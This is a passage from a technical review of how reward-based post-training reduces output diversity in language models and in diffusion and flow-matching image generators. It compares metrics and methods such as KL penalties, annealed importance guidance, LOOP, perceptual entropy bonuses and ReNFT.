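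The exact shares are uncertain. The published distances for the final Think and Instruct models give 91% to 95% on IFEval and 62% to 65% on MBPP. For Think on MBPP, the distance fell by 0.202 among all programs and by 0.132 among correct ones, so the share is 65%. The 38% in the text may instead be the share of the loss that comes from removing errors. The same calculation gives 60% to 71% in maths, so MBPP would be similar to maths. Syntax trees also suggest real narrowing on MBPP, since the average difference between those of two correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

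The HumanEval share is the least reliable. Measuring the distance among correct programs requires at least two correct programs for a problem, and the base model solved 14% of the 164 problems in 16 tries. Its figure comes from at most 23 problems, which were probably among the easiest. The tuned models' figures cover many more problems, so part of the difference could come from which problems were counted rather than from the models.

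### What narrower answers cost

Variety among answers helps majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from several samples. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, which matches the final Instruct model's accuracy with one sample. Voting raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this small gain to Think's near-identical answers, but Think was already 93% accurate and had little room to improve.

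They also made a fairer comparison, between models of equal accuracy. When they suppressed Think's reasoning, its accuracy on a set of algebra problems fell to 49%, level with the RL-Zero model trained on maths. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied as Think's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. The two models have the same reward but very different diversity, which is another problem for the idea that a single curve relates the two.

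To test whether reasoning before answering makes answers uniform, the researchers started each answer with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to reply at once. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task and conclude that the loss of diversity is built into the model's weights.

Their tables support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. Without reasoning, the distance between Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. The summaries also got much worse, with win rates falling from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail. Turning off reasoning is therefore not a practical way to recover useful variety, but it does show that some of the loss is reversible.

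### Does the type of reward matter?

The RL-Zero runs start from the same model and differ mainly in their rewards and prompts. Averaged over all tasks, the run with instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity, the run with code rewards kept 88%, and the run with maths rewards fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards remove more diversity, because a program that must pass tests can vary less than an answer that only has to follow a format.

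This is plausible, but the ordering rests on few runs and is not very stable:

- The 99% depends heavily on CRUXEval, a task of predicting what a program will output, where the distance doubled from 0.239 to 0.491. Without that task, the average is 93%.
- The run with general rewards, which should be among the least specific, kept only 87%.
- On eight tasks outside maths and code, the ordinary code run kept 85% of the base model's diversity, while the longer code run kept 94%. The gap between two runs with the same type of reward is almost as large as the gap between the highest and lowest types.

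On the code tasks, the results are closer to what the explanation predicts. The ordinary code run kept 90% of the base model's diversity, and the general run kept nearly all of it.

### Metrics that move in opposite directions

The measured loss also depends on the metric. Averaged over all tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective kinds of output to 1.8. But the adjusted n-gram count stayed level or rose on many tasks. For Think's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A curve fitted to the n-gram count for stories would show quality and diversity rising together.

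Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as richer wording around the same content. But part of the rise may occur because base models often repeat themselves within a single output, which lowers their n-gram count without making separate outputs more alike.

On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its embedding distance, but its logical score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Its answers used similar language but still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. The researchers can't tell whether these contradictions reflect different viewpoints or inconsistency. Instruct's logical score fell to 0.95, so its answers agreed slightly more often than they contradicted each other.

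Token entropy can also be a misleading measure of what a model can do. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO lowered Think's entropy but improved its pass@k on two sets of competition maths problems at every k up to 32.

### Evidence from other models

All 13 checkpoints are the same size and come from a single model family by one developer. Several benchmarks, including HumanEval and IFEval, overlap with the training data. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. At 1.0, the base model's average distance would have been 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the losses would look somewhat larger.

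OLMo 2, an older model from the same developer, shows a similar pattern. Khoriaty and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning accounted for about three quarters of its loss of variety, DPO for about a fifth and reinforcement learning for under 3%. On a second set of prompts, chosen to invite varied answers, the shares were 63%, 32% and 5%. The base model received the prompts as plain text and the later models received them in a chat format, which may have added to the loss measured after supervised fine-tuning.

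The main weakness of the Olmo comparison is that nobody varied one factor at a time. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to collect training answers from more models, but they did not test this. A test would require fine-tuning the same base model twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two models and once with answers from many.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran controlled experiments, but they varied the amount of training rather than the source of the data. They used questions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural contrast such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models to prefer one side. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning from human feedback to Llama-3.1.

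Under all three methods, more training made the preferred side more dominant on new questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side almost every time after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. In the other two methods, a weaker KL penalty had a similar effect to more training. So when the data and method are fixed, diversity falls steadily as optimisation increases, as a tradeoff curve requires. The Olmo results suggest such a curve would apply only to the set-up it was measured in.

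Dierking and colleagues also measured whether a model can still give the other answer when a prompt explicitly asks for it, which the Olmo study did not. This ability declined with training too, mostly because the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the default preference mostly intact. A model's ordinary samples can therefore stay uniform while its ability to produce alternatives on request recovers, and a metric based on repeated samples from one neutral prompt would miss that recovery.

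## Reward against variety in diffusion image models

Reward training also makes the output of image generators less varied, often visibly so. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tuned Stable Diffusion XL on a learned preference score and prompted both the base and tuned models for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The base model varied the pose and background from image to image, while the tuned model produced almost the same picture every time.

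A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over about 20 to 50 steps. At each step, a neural network guided by the prompt estimates the remaining noise and removes part of it. A reward model then scores the finished image. Reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO treat each denoising step as a random choice and make the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. Because the reward model is also a neural network, gradient methods such as DRaFT can calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and carry that signal back through the last denoising steps to the generator's weights.

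### Measuring variety between images

The usual measure of diversity is embedding distance, as for text, and the result depends on which network supplies the features. CLIP features mostly reflect content because CLIP was trained to match images with captions. LPIPS compares features position by position, so it is sensitive to layout and texture. DreamSim approximates people's judgements of which images look alike.

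Jena and colleagues instead measured how far the tuned model's whole set of images differed from the base model's. One of their measures, the Fréchet Inception distance, also gets worse when the style changes, as it would if a model turned every photograph into a painting but kept all the poses. They therefore added a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the two sets are spread in feature space.

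The base model scores perfectly on all these measures by definition, so the curves can't show variety rising above its starting level. On the spectral distance, a model more varied than its base would even score worse than the base.

### The first sweeps

Jena and colleagues argue that collapse is inevitable when training maximises reward and nothing else. A model's average reward can't exceed the score of the single best image, and it reaches that score only by producing nothing else. For example, a model that splits its output equally between images scoring 0.90 and 0.89 averages 0.895, so it can raise its average by dropping the second image, even if people like both equally. The argument applies even to a perfect reward, so Jena and colleagues reject the view of DRaFT's developers that such collapse points to deficiencies in the reward.

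The proof is correct, but it applies only to the end result of unlimited training, without a penalty, of a model that can represent any distribution. It doesn't show how quickly variety disappears during training or how much reward the model gains for each loss of variety. If several images tie for the highest score, as A and B did in the three-answer example, any mixture of them is optimal, so some variety can survive. Jena and colleagues assume only that the reward is not flat at its maximum, which rules out ties over a whole range of images.

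To see what happens before the end, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL on two preference scores, PickScore and HPSv2. They then compared three ways of giving up some reward to keep variety.

The first was a KL penalty, tested at eight strengths between 0.1 and 50. The exact KL between two diffusion models has no simple formula, so the penalty used the squared difference between the two models' noise estimates, summed over the steps. Each strength required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours, so a full sweep took 256 GPU-hours.

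A penalty strength that works for one architecture can be 100 times too high for another. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. In theory, a very strong penalty should leave the base model unchanged, so the breakdown probably reflects unstable training and not a point on the tradeoff curve.

The second method, LoRA scaling, needs no further training. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additions to them. Multiplying these additions by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model partway between the base and the tuned one. Jena and colleagues show that, near the optimum, this is equivalent to penalising the distance between the base and tuned weights. A penalty of strength a corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(1 + a), so a penalty of 1 halves the additions.

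LoRA scaling tended to give a better tradeoff than the KL penalty with PickScore but a worse one with HPSv2, so even the ranking of the two methods depended on the reward.

### Annealed importance guidance

The third method was their own, annealed importance guidance. It relies on a difference between the denoising steps. The early steps settle the broad composition of an image, while the later ones fill in detail. A penalty that applies equally to all steps therefore restricts the late steps more than it needs to. Annealed importance guidance lets the base model control the early steps and hands over gradually to the tuned model. With t counting down from T to 0, the base model's share of each step is

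γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

The share falls from 100% at the start to 0% at the end. At the halfway point, it is 50% with p = 1 and 75% with p = 2. Changing p moves the output along a tradeoff curve without retraining, although each step needs an estimate from both models.

On both architectures and both rewards, this method kept more variety at a given reward than the other two, but its lead was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and over 1,500 votes, people also found its images more varied and of higher quality than those of the tuned model alone. That study did not include the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, so it doesn't show which of the three methods people would prefer.

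The method assumes that every composition the base model might choose has a high-reward version nearby. This is reasonable for a change of style. It is less likely to hold when the composition is wrong, as when the prompt asks for five rabbits and the early steps have laid out three. Jena and colleagues accordingly report little improvement in how well images match their prompts.

### Newer methods and better tradeoffs

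*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* called its tradeoffs "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no alternative had both more reward and more variety. That was true among the methods compared in 2024, and later methods have been tested against stronger baselines.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, introduced SQDF, which combines reward gradients with a KL penalty. For a half-finished image, a second network predicts the final result in a single step, and the reward of that prediction guides the current denoising step. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and plotted training paths and sweeps of the penalty strength, measuring diversity with LPIPS and DreamSim distances.

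The training paths differed greatly between methods. On an aesthetic score, DRaFT reached high rewards, but its images became similar abstract textures that no longer matched the prompts. DDPO lost variety quickly and never reached a comparable reward. SQDF kept more variety at the same reward. In the sweeps, it also mostly beat versions of DRaFT and DDPO that had their own KL penalties, so the penalty alone does not explain its advantage.

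The clearest numbers come from a test that limited how many times each method could query the true aesthetic score. SEIKO, an earlier gradient method with a KL penalty, reached a score of 7.80 with a DreamSim distance of 0.24. SQDF reached 7.87 with a distance of 0.53. PPO with a KL penalty reached 6.63 with a distance of 0.44, so it had less reward and less variety than SQDF.

Some parts of SQDF may only move a model along the curve between reward and variety. Removing its store of past images raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered the DreamSim distance, a measure of variety, from 0.58 to 0.56. Removing the second network lowered the score to 7.10 and raised the distance to 0.62. All three versions could therefore lie on a single curve, at different distances from the base model, although Kang and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the store preserves variety.

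Comparing methods at the same reward, or at the same diversity, avoids this problem. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) aimed to make both comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method trains only a few denoising steps at first and adds more later. While generating training images, it drops unpromising ones partway through and branches promising ones into several versions. The reward is a CLIP score for how well an image matches its prompt.

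One comparison, in which every tuned model had a KL penalty, compared diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. At the fixed reward, the reported diversity was 1.300 for iADD, 1.286 for DPOK and 1.278 for B²-DiffuRL (the last two are earlier reinforcement learning methods). At the fixed diversity, the reported rewards were 0.380, 0.358 and 0.365, respectively. iADD is ahead on both measures, but the order of the other two depends on which quantity is fixed, as happens when two curves cross. However, these figures give iADD a reward of 0.38 at diversities of both 1.300 and 1.285, so they may instead describe one checkpoint per method.

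The diversity measure, a version of the Inception Score, also has problems. The score is 1 when all images are alike and rises when each image is distinctive and the whole set is varied. Neupane and colleagues computed it over 1,080 images from 45 prompts, so a model that repeated the same picture for each prompt could still score well because the prompts differ. For prompts about animals doing human activities, they also measured the LPIPS distance between images from the same prompt.

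| Method | CLIP score | Inception Score | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed importance guidance | 0.353 | 1.315 | 0.753 |
| iADD | 0.383 | 1.304 | 0.769 |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 1.292 | 0.745 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 1.275 | 0.762 |
| iADD combined with GRPO | 0.413 | 1.294 | 0.778 |

Annealed importance guidance is the most varied of the five models when diversity is measured by Inception Score, and higher rewards mostly go with lower diversity, as in the familiar tradeoff. The results differ under LPIPS distance, where annealed importance guidance is the second least varied and the model with the highest reward is also the most varied. We can also learn little about the whole curve for annealed importance guidance from a single setting of p, because a different p would give a different point.

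On another task, which rewarded straight lines that converge correctly in perspective, iADD raised the reward from 0.611 to 0.776 and the Inception Score from 1.274 to 1.288. Neupane and colleagues suggest that sharper images score higher on both measures, and they doubt that the Inception Score is reliable here. iADD improves the tradeoff but uses more compute, needing 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a CLIP score that DDPO reached in 2.6.

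### Whether to train the early steps

These methods differ in how they treat the early denoising steps. Annealed importance guidance limits the tuned model's influence on them. SQDF does something similar during training by discounting the reward at early steps. With a discount of 0.9 per step and 50 steps, the reward at the first step has about 0.6% of its weight at the last. Removing the discount raised the final aesthetic score but sharply reduced diversity.

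Neupane and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a small change to an early step can alter the final image a great deal. A model that can change only the late steps therefore has to distort them heavily to earn the same reward. In their experiments, updating any five of the 20 steps preserved more diversity than updating only late steps, and more than updating all 20 at a comparable reward.

Both sides could be right about their own set-ups. The DRaFT runs of Jena and colleagues computed gradients through the last step only, but this also changed the early steps as a side effect, because the same network carries out both. iADD trains the early steps directly on the final reward. Protecting the early steps may help mainly when training has changed them by accident.

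### More samples per prompt

A method can also raise reward and variety together. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOOP, a modified PPO that generates k images for each prompt and, like RLOO, compares each image's reward with the average of the others. If four images score 5, 6, 7 and 8, the last one is credited with 8 − 6 = 2. This makes the training signal less noisy than using one image at a time. LOOP has no KL penalty.

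Stable Diffusion 2 reached an average aesthetic score of 6.68 under PPO. Under LOOP, it reached 6.73 with k = 2, 7.12 with k = 3 and 7.71 with k = 4. Gupta and colleagues also plotted reward against the average CLIP distance between images for four animal prompts. PPO had the lowest diversity on every prompt, and LOOP with k = 4 had the highest reward while keeping diversity high.

The PPO curve showed the tradeoff for one noisy optimiser rather than the best achievable tradeoff, so a developer who had only the PPO results would have wrongly concluded that reaching a score of 7.7 required a further loss of variety. However, the comparison covers only four prompts, and LOOP with k = 4 generates four times as many images per prompt as PPO, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

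### Best-of-n and the top of the reward range

Lost variety can also reduce what a user gains from generating several images and keeping the best. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, derive an exact equation for this. Let Q(u) be the reward that a fraction u of a model's images fall below, so that Q(0.5) is the median reward. Let ΔQ(u) be the tuned model's Q(u) minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. The winner of n draws has position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the same density that gives the KL of best-of-n. The tuned model's advantage in best-of-n reward is therefore

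Aₙ = ∫ ΔQ(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

With n = 1, every part of the reward range has equal weight. With n = 128, the top 1% of images has 72% of the weight, so the advantage depends almost entirely on whether training improved the best images.

Suppose that training raises the lowest 90% of rewards by 0.1 and lowers the top 10% by 0.1. The trained model's average advantage over the base model for the best of n images is then 0.1 × (2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1). It is 0.08 for a single image, 0.03 for the best of four and −0.01 for the best of eight, and it approaches −0.1 for large n. The base model does better with seven or more images.

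Wang and Ying tested versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had gone through several kinds of reinforcement learning. They generated 128 images per prompt and found a different pattern on each of three tasks:

- **Reversal.** On GenEval2, whose prompts combine several objects, counts and attributes, the tuned models were better with one image, but the base model overtook all of them as n grew.
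- **A shrinking advantage.** On TextInVision, which tests written text inside images, the tuned models stayed ahead, but the base model nearly caught up as both approached the maximum score.
- **A lasting advantage.** On PartiPrompts, with HPSv2 as the reward, the tuned models kept roughly the same lead at every n.

The table gives average scores on GenEval2. Guidance is a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence. QUPO is Wang and Ying's own method.

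| Model | 1 image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with guidance | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.685 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.479 | 0.647 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.240 | 0.364 | 0.488 | 0.644 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.533 | 0.700 |
| Base model, without guidance | 0.100 | 0.238 | 0.405 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.415 | 0.561 |
| AWM | 0.204 | 0.324 | 0.439 | 0.581 |

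DiffusionNFT and AWM run without guidance, so Wang and Ying compare them with the base model also run without guidance. Both methods stay ahead of it until at least 16 images. People would normally use the base model with guidance, and compared with that version, both methods are already behind at four images.

This reversal is the image counterpart of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found in maths, since best-of-n reward equals pass@n when the reward is pass or fail. The reversal also depended on prompt difficulty. The tuned models had a large lead with one image on the simplest GenEval2 prompts, but lost most of it as n grew. On the most complex prompts, they gained little with one image and were worse than the base model at n = 128.

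The equation concerns variation in reward, not in appearance. Like pass@k, best-of-n reward can be high even if a model always returns the same output, so the lasting advantage on PartiPrompts doesn't show that those models still produce varied images.

None of these five studies fitted a formula to the tradeoff between reward and diversity, though other researchers have fitted an entropy formula to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. The groups led by Jena, Kang, Neupane and Gupta only plotted measured points, so their results don't forecast untested settings. Wang and Ying's equation is an identity that requires the tuned model's rewards, so it can't forecast the outcome of training either. They present the close match between the measured ΔQ and the three patterns as support for their account, but the equation guarantees this match because both come from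 the same 128 rewards per prompt.

A better test is whether ΔQ from one set of prompts predicts the pattern on another. On GenEval2, FlowGRPO had lowered the top of the reward range. On a second benchmark, ConceptMix, it again scored higher with one image (0.455 against 0.411) and lower with 128 (0.823 against 0.854). ΔQ correctly predicted the direction of the effect, though not its size, but both benchmarks test similar skills.

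QUPO gives the best images in each group more influence by maximising a weighted sum of best-of-k rewards, for several values of k, instead of the average reward of one image. On GenEval2 it stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 images. On ConceptMix its lead at 128 was only 0.002, so it preserved the base model's best images there but did not improve on them. It also earned less reward than FlowGRPO on the task it was trained for, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.91 after a similar amount of training.

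## An entropy curve for flow-matching image models

Cui and colleagues' formula relates reward to token entropy, so it can't apply directly to image generators that produce no tokens. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to adapt it in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*. They show that the obvious image counterpart of token entropy can't change during training, so they instead measure entropy in the feature space of an image encoder. They propose that reward follows the same exponential curve as a function of this new entropy.

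Flow-matching models include FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Such a model learns from straight lines between images and random noise. The point at time t on a line is (1 − t) × image + t × noise, and the network learns the line's direction at each point. Like a diffusion model, it generates an image in small steps, going from noise at t = 1 to an image at t = 0. It works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

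### Why the usual entropy stays constant

Once the starting noise is fixed, this process always gives the same image. Reinforcement learning needs random choices with known probabilities, so Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to these models, adds fresh noise at every step:

next latent = μ + s·ε

Here μ is the network's prediction, ε is a vector of standard normal noise, and s is the size of the noise, which follows a preset schedule. Training changes only μ.

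The policy entropy of a step is the average of −log p for the next latent. For a normal distribution in d dimensions,

−log p = ‖next latent − μ‖² / (2s²) + (d/2) log(2πs²)

The difference between the next latent and μ is s·ε, so the first term equals ‖ε‖²/2, which averages d/2. The entropy is therefore d/2 + (d/2) log(2πs²), which depends only on the number of dimensions and the noise schedule, not on the prediction μ.

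Suppose an image is a single number. Depending on the starting noise, the base model predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the last step adds noise of size 0.1. Fine-tuning makes the model predict +1 every time. The entropy of the last step is −0.88 nats before and after fine-tuning (the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative). But the entropy of the finished images falls by log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the model no longer produces images near −1.

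For a flow-matching model, the step entropies add up to the entropy of the whole path from noise to image, but the user sees only the final image. In the example, the path's entropy stays constant because greater uncertainty about which starting noise led to the image exactly offsets the lost variety of images. Language models don't have this problem, because a text consists of its tokens, so the token entropies along an answer add up to the entropy of the whole answer.

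Tan and colleagues found that policy entropy stayed nearly flat during Flow-GRPO training, as the formula requires, while the variance between images fell both in pixels and in the reward model's features. They also generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts with FLUX. The Vendi score, computed with features from the vision network DINO, fell from 5.14 before training to 2.82 after.

The constant entropy doesn't explain why variety falls. For that, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, give a simple model in which each kind of image has a share w of the output and an average reward r:

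rate of change of w = w × (r − average reward of all images)

If two kinds of image start with equal shares and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favor of the higher-reward kind grow as exp(0.1 × time) and reach 99 to 1 at time 46. This agrees with Jena and colleagues' argument that collapse is inevitable, and adds a rate of collapse. An ordinary entropy bonus can't counteract this in a flow-matching model, because training can't change the entropy it rewards.

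### Entropy in feature space

Tan and colleagues replace policy entropy with what they call perceptual entropy. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Take the latent x after a denoising step, and the prediction m that the model made for that step before its latest update.
2. Decode both into pixels.
3. Pass both pictures through an image encoder, which gives the feature vectors φ(x) and φ(m).
4. Compute ‖φ(x) − φ(m)‖² / (2s²), add the same kind of constant as before, and average over steps and images.

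The result is high when the noise added in one step changes the features a lot. For small steps, the change in features is approximately J·s·ε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the latent. The noise size s then cancels, and the average of the first term is half the sum of the squared entries of J. If the features were the latent itself, this average would be d/2, the constant from the earlier formula.

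Perceptual entropy therefore measures how sensitive the encoder is to noise around the images the model produces, and does not directly measure how much those images differ from one another. In the one-number example, an encoder that is equally sensitive near −1 and +1 would give the same perceptual entropy before and after the collapse. The paper relates perceptual entropy, through an approximation, only to the variance around a single step's prediction. On their project page, Tan and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is proportional to the variance of the samples. The two variances may well fall together in real training, but the definition does not guarantee it.

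### The proposed curve and its evidence

The proposed relation is

R = −a·exp(H_perc) + b

where H_perc is perceptual entropy and R is the reward. Tan and colleagues support it with plots of reward against perceptual entropy. Their text gives no values for a and b, no R² or other measure of fit, and no count of the runs or checkpoints behind the plots. It does not say whether the coefficients differ between base models or rewards. They also report no forecast of later training from early steps, as Cui and colleagues did.

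The image version of the formula is more flexible than the original because the scale of the encoder's features is arbitrary. Doubling every feature multiplies the squared-distance term by four, whereas token probabilities completely determine token entropy.

For example, suppose that term falls from 0.6 to 0.3 during training. The formula then predicts that 54% of the reward gain has happened when the term is halfway down. If the features are doubled, the term falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and the prediction at the same checkpoint becomes 65%. The choice of scale works like a third free coefficient, which makes a good fit easier to obtain and less informative.

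### The choice of encoder

For learned rewards, Tan and colleagues usually take the features from the reward model itself, because this adds almost no computation. In the FLUX experiments, the reward was PickScore and the features came from PickScore's encoder. Reward and entropy are then both functions of the same features, so a relation between them may partly reflect how that network is built. Perceptual entropy also changes little with variety that has little effect on these features. If the features hardly change with the direction a person is facing, the image model could lose half its poses without much change in perceptual entropy.

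A model could also exploit a bonus for perceptual entropy, for instance by generating images whose features react strongly to noise that people can't see. An independent encoder reduces the first two risks, and Tan and colleagues also ran their main comparison with DINO features.

Tan and colleagues tested two bonuses. Perc-EC adds λ times the perceptual entropy score to each image's reward. Perc-VC adds the same score minus the ordinary −log p of the step. The subtracted term is constant on average, but for a single image it corrects for the size of the random noise. Adding such terms to the loss separately made training unstable, so they added them to the reward before GRPO normalises rewards within each group.

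The table shows results for FLUX. The last two columns are Vendi scores computed with DINO and CLIP features.

| Training method | Encoder for the bonus | PickScore | Vendi, DINO | Vendi, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.226 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| Flow-GRPO | – | 0.243 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | – | 0.233 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | – | 0.240 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
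| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | PickScore | 0.246 | 3.61 | 2.17 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | PickScore | 0.240 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | PickScore | 0.240 | 5.44 | 7.33 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | PickScore | 0.235 | 6.41 | 6.73 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.10 | DINO | 0.237 | 6.88 | 3.94 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | DINO | 0.233 | 6.72 | 5.18 |

Measured variety depends on the encoder. At λ = 0.10, both bonuses gave a higher DINO score when they used DINO features and a higher CLIP score when they used PickScore features. The CLIP result is unsurprising because PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP model. Perc-VC's CLIP score was 7.33 with PickScore features and 3.94 with DINO features, so a curve of reward against variety would look very different in the two spaces.

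Still, the PickScore versions also raised the DINO score, so the gains extend beyond the space in which the bonus operates. In a blind study with 20 participants and 100 judgements, people chose Perc-EC over Flow-GRPO for diversity 82% of the time and preferred it overall 64% of the time. For image quality, 38% of judgements favoured Perc-EC and 43% favoured Flow-GRPO.

### What the bonuses do to the curve

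The Perc-VC run with λ = 0.03 had a higher reward than Flow-GRPO and more varied images. Tan and colleagues also report that Perc-VC kept perceptual entropy higher during training. If both methods followed a single falling curve, higher entropy would have meant lower reward. As with the language models, the curve can at best describe runs in which nobody intervenes. A developer who used it to estimate how much variety must be lost to reach a given PickScore would overestimate the loss. With λ = 0.10, Perc-VC kept 82% of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore and produced more varied images than the base model on both Vendi scores.

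It is less certain that perceptual entropy is responsible. In one ablation, Tan and colleagues replaced perceptual entropy with ordinary step entropy in the Perc-EC reward. The average DINO distance between images was 0.54 under Flow-GRPO, 0.61 with this substitute and 0.66 with perceptual entropy. The substitute rewards only large random noise, which the model can't control, yet it accounts for more than half of the improvement. Perhaps the extra randomness in the reward slows the model's concentration on one kind of image. Repeated runs would help show how much of these differences is due to chance.

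The KL comparison is also limited, since the table has only one penalty strength. A full sweep might include a better point.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the reward was GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 0.63 to 0.95, and Perc-EC raised it to 0.97. The bonus therefore did not harm the reward, but the comparison includes no diversity scores, so it does not measure the tradeoff. Tan and colleagues did track diversity on the text-to-video model Wan2.1, and found that Perc-EC preserved it while Flow-GRPO and an ordinary entropy bonus both reduced it as reward rose.

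### Rewarding rare kinds of image

DiverseGRPO protects variety without using entropy. For each prompt, it clusters the generated images by DreamSim distance and gives each image a bonus proportional to √(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the size of the image's cluster. If 9 of 12 images show an elephant from the front and 3 show it from the side, √(N/n) is 1.15 for a front view and 2 for a side view. The bonus counteracts the growth of the larger cluster in the model above.

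The second part of the method is a penalty on the early denoising steps. Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety between images, which fits Jena and colleagues' reason for protecting those steps. An ordinary KL penalty divides the change in the prediction by the variance of the noise. Because the noise is largest early on, the penalty is weakest in the steps that affect variety most. DiverseGRPO removes the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

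Liu and colleagues compared it with Flow-GRPO in three settings.

| Model and reward | DreamSim distance, Flow-GRPO | DreamSim distance, DiverseGRPO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 19% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 14% |

DiverseGRPO scored slightly higher on all four quality measures in every setting, so the added variety did not reduce measured quality. But the bonus uses DreamSim distances, so a rise in that metric partly reflects direct optimisation. The baseline also had no KL penalty, because a penalty would have slowed its improvement too much for a comparison at equal quality. Some of the gain may therefore come from simply having a penalty.

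### Repairing a collapsed model

A developer who has already trained a model may prefer to restore its variety instead of starting again. *ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained with DiffusionNFT, one of the methods that Wang and Ying tested on best-of-n. DiffusionNFT trains a model towards its high-reward images and away from its low-reward ones. It is fast, but it reduced variety the most in these experiments. After training on PickScore, the model tended to produce warm-toned, detailed portraits of women when given no prompt. After training on GenEval, it put objects on plain white backgrounds, which make them easier to count.

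The repair takes 50 training steps. For each prompt, ReNFT generates two images from the same starting noise. In the first, the base model replaces the tuned model at every third denoising step. In the second, the tuned model runs without the prompt at every third step, which brings out its habitual style. The image with the higher original reward wins, and the model is trained towards the winner and away from the loser. With PickScore, at least half the winners must be images made with the base model.

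Bao and colleagues also picked prompts as unlike the habitual style as possible. With random prompts, reward followed almost the same course, but variety rose only briefly and then fell below its starting level.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a separate model for each reward. *E²PO*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, alters the prompt's representation during training so that images in a group stay different enough for GRPO to learn from. The E²PO figures in the table come from a reproduction by Bao and colleagues.

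| Method | PickScore | DreamSim distance | GenEval | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.90 | 0.122 | 0.802 | 0.176 |
| DiverseGRPO | 22.99 | 0.163 | 0.869 | 0.198 |
| E²PO | 23.17 | 0.166 | 0.921 | 0.204 |
| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| ReNFT | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

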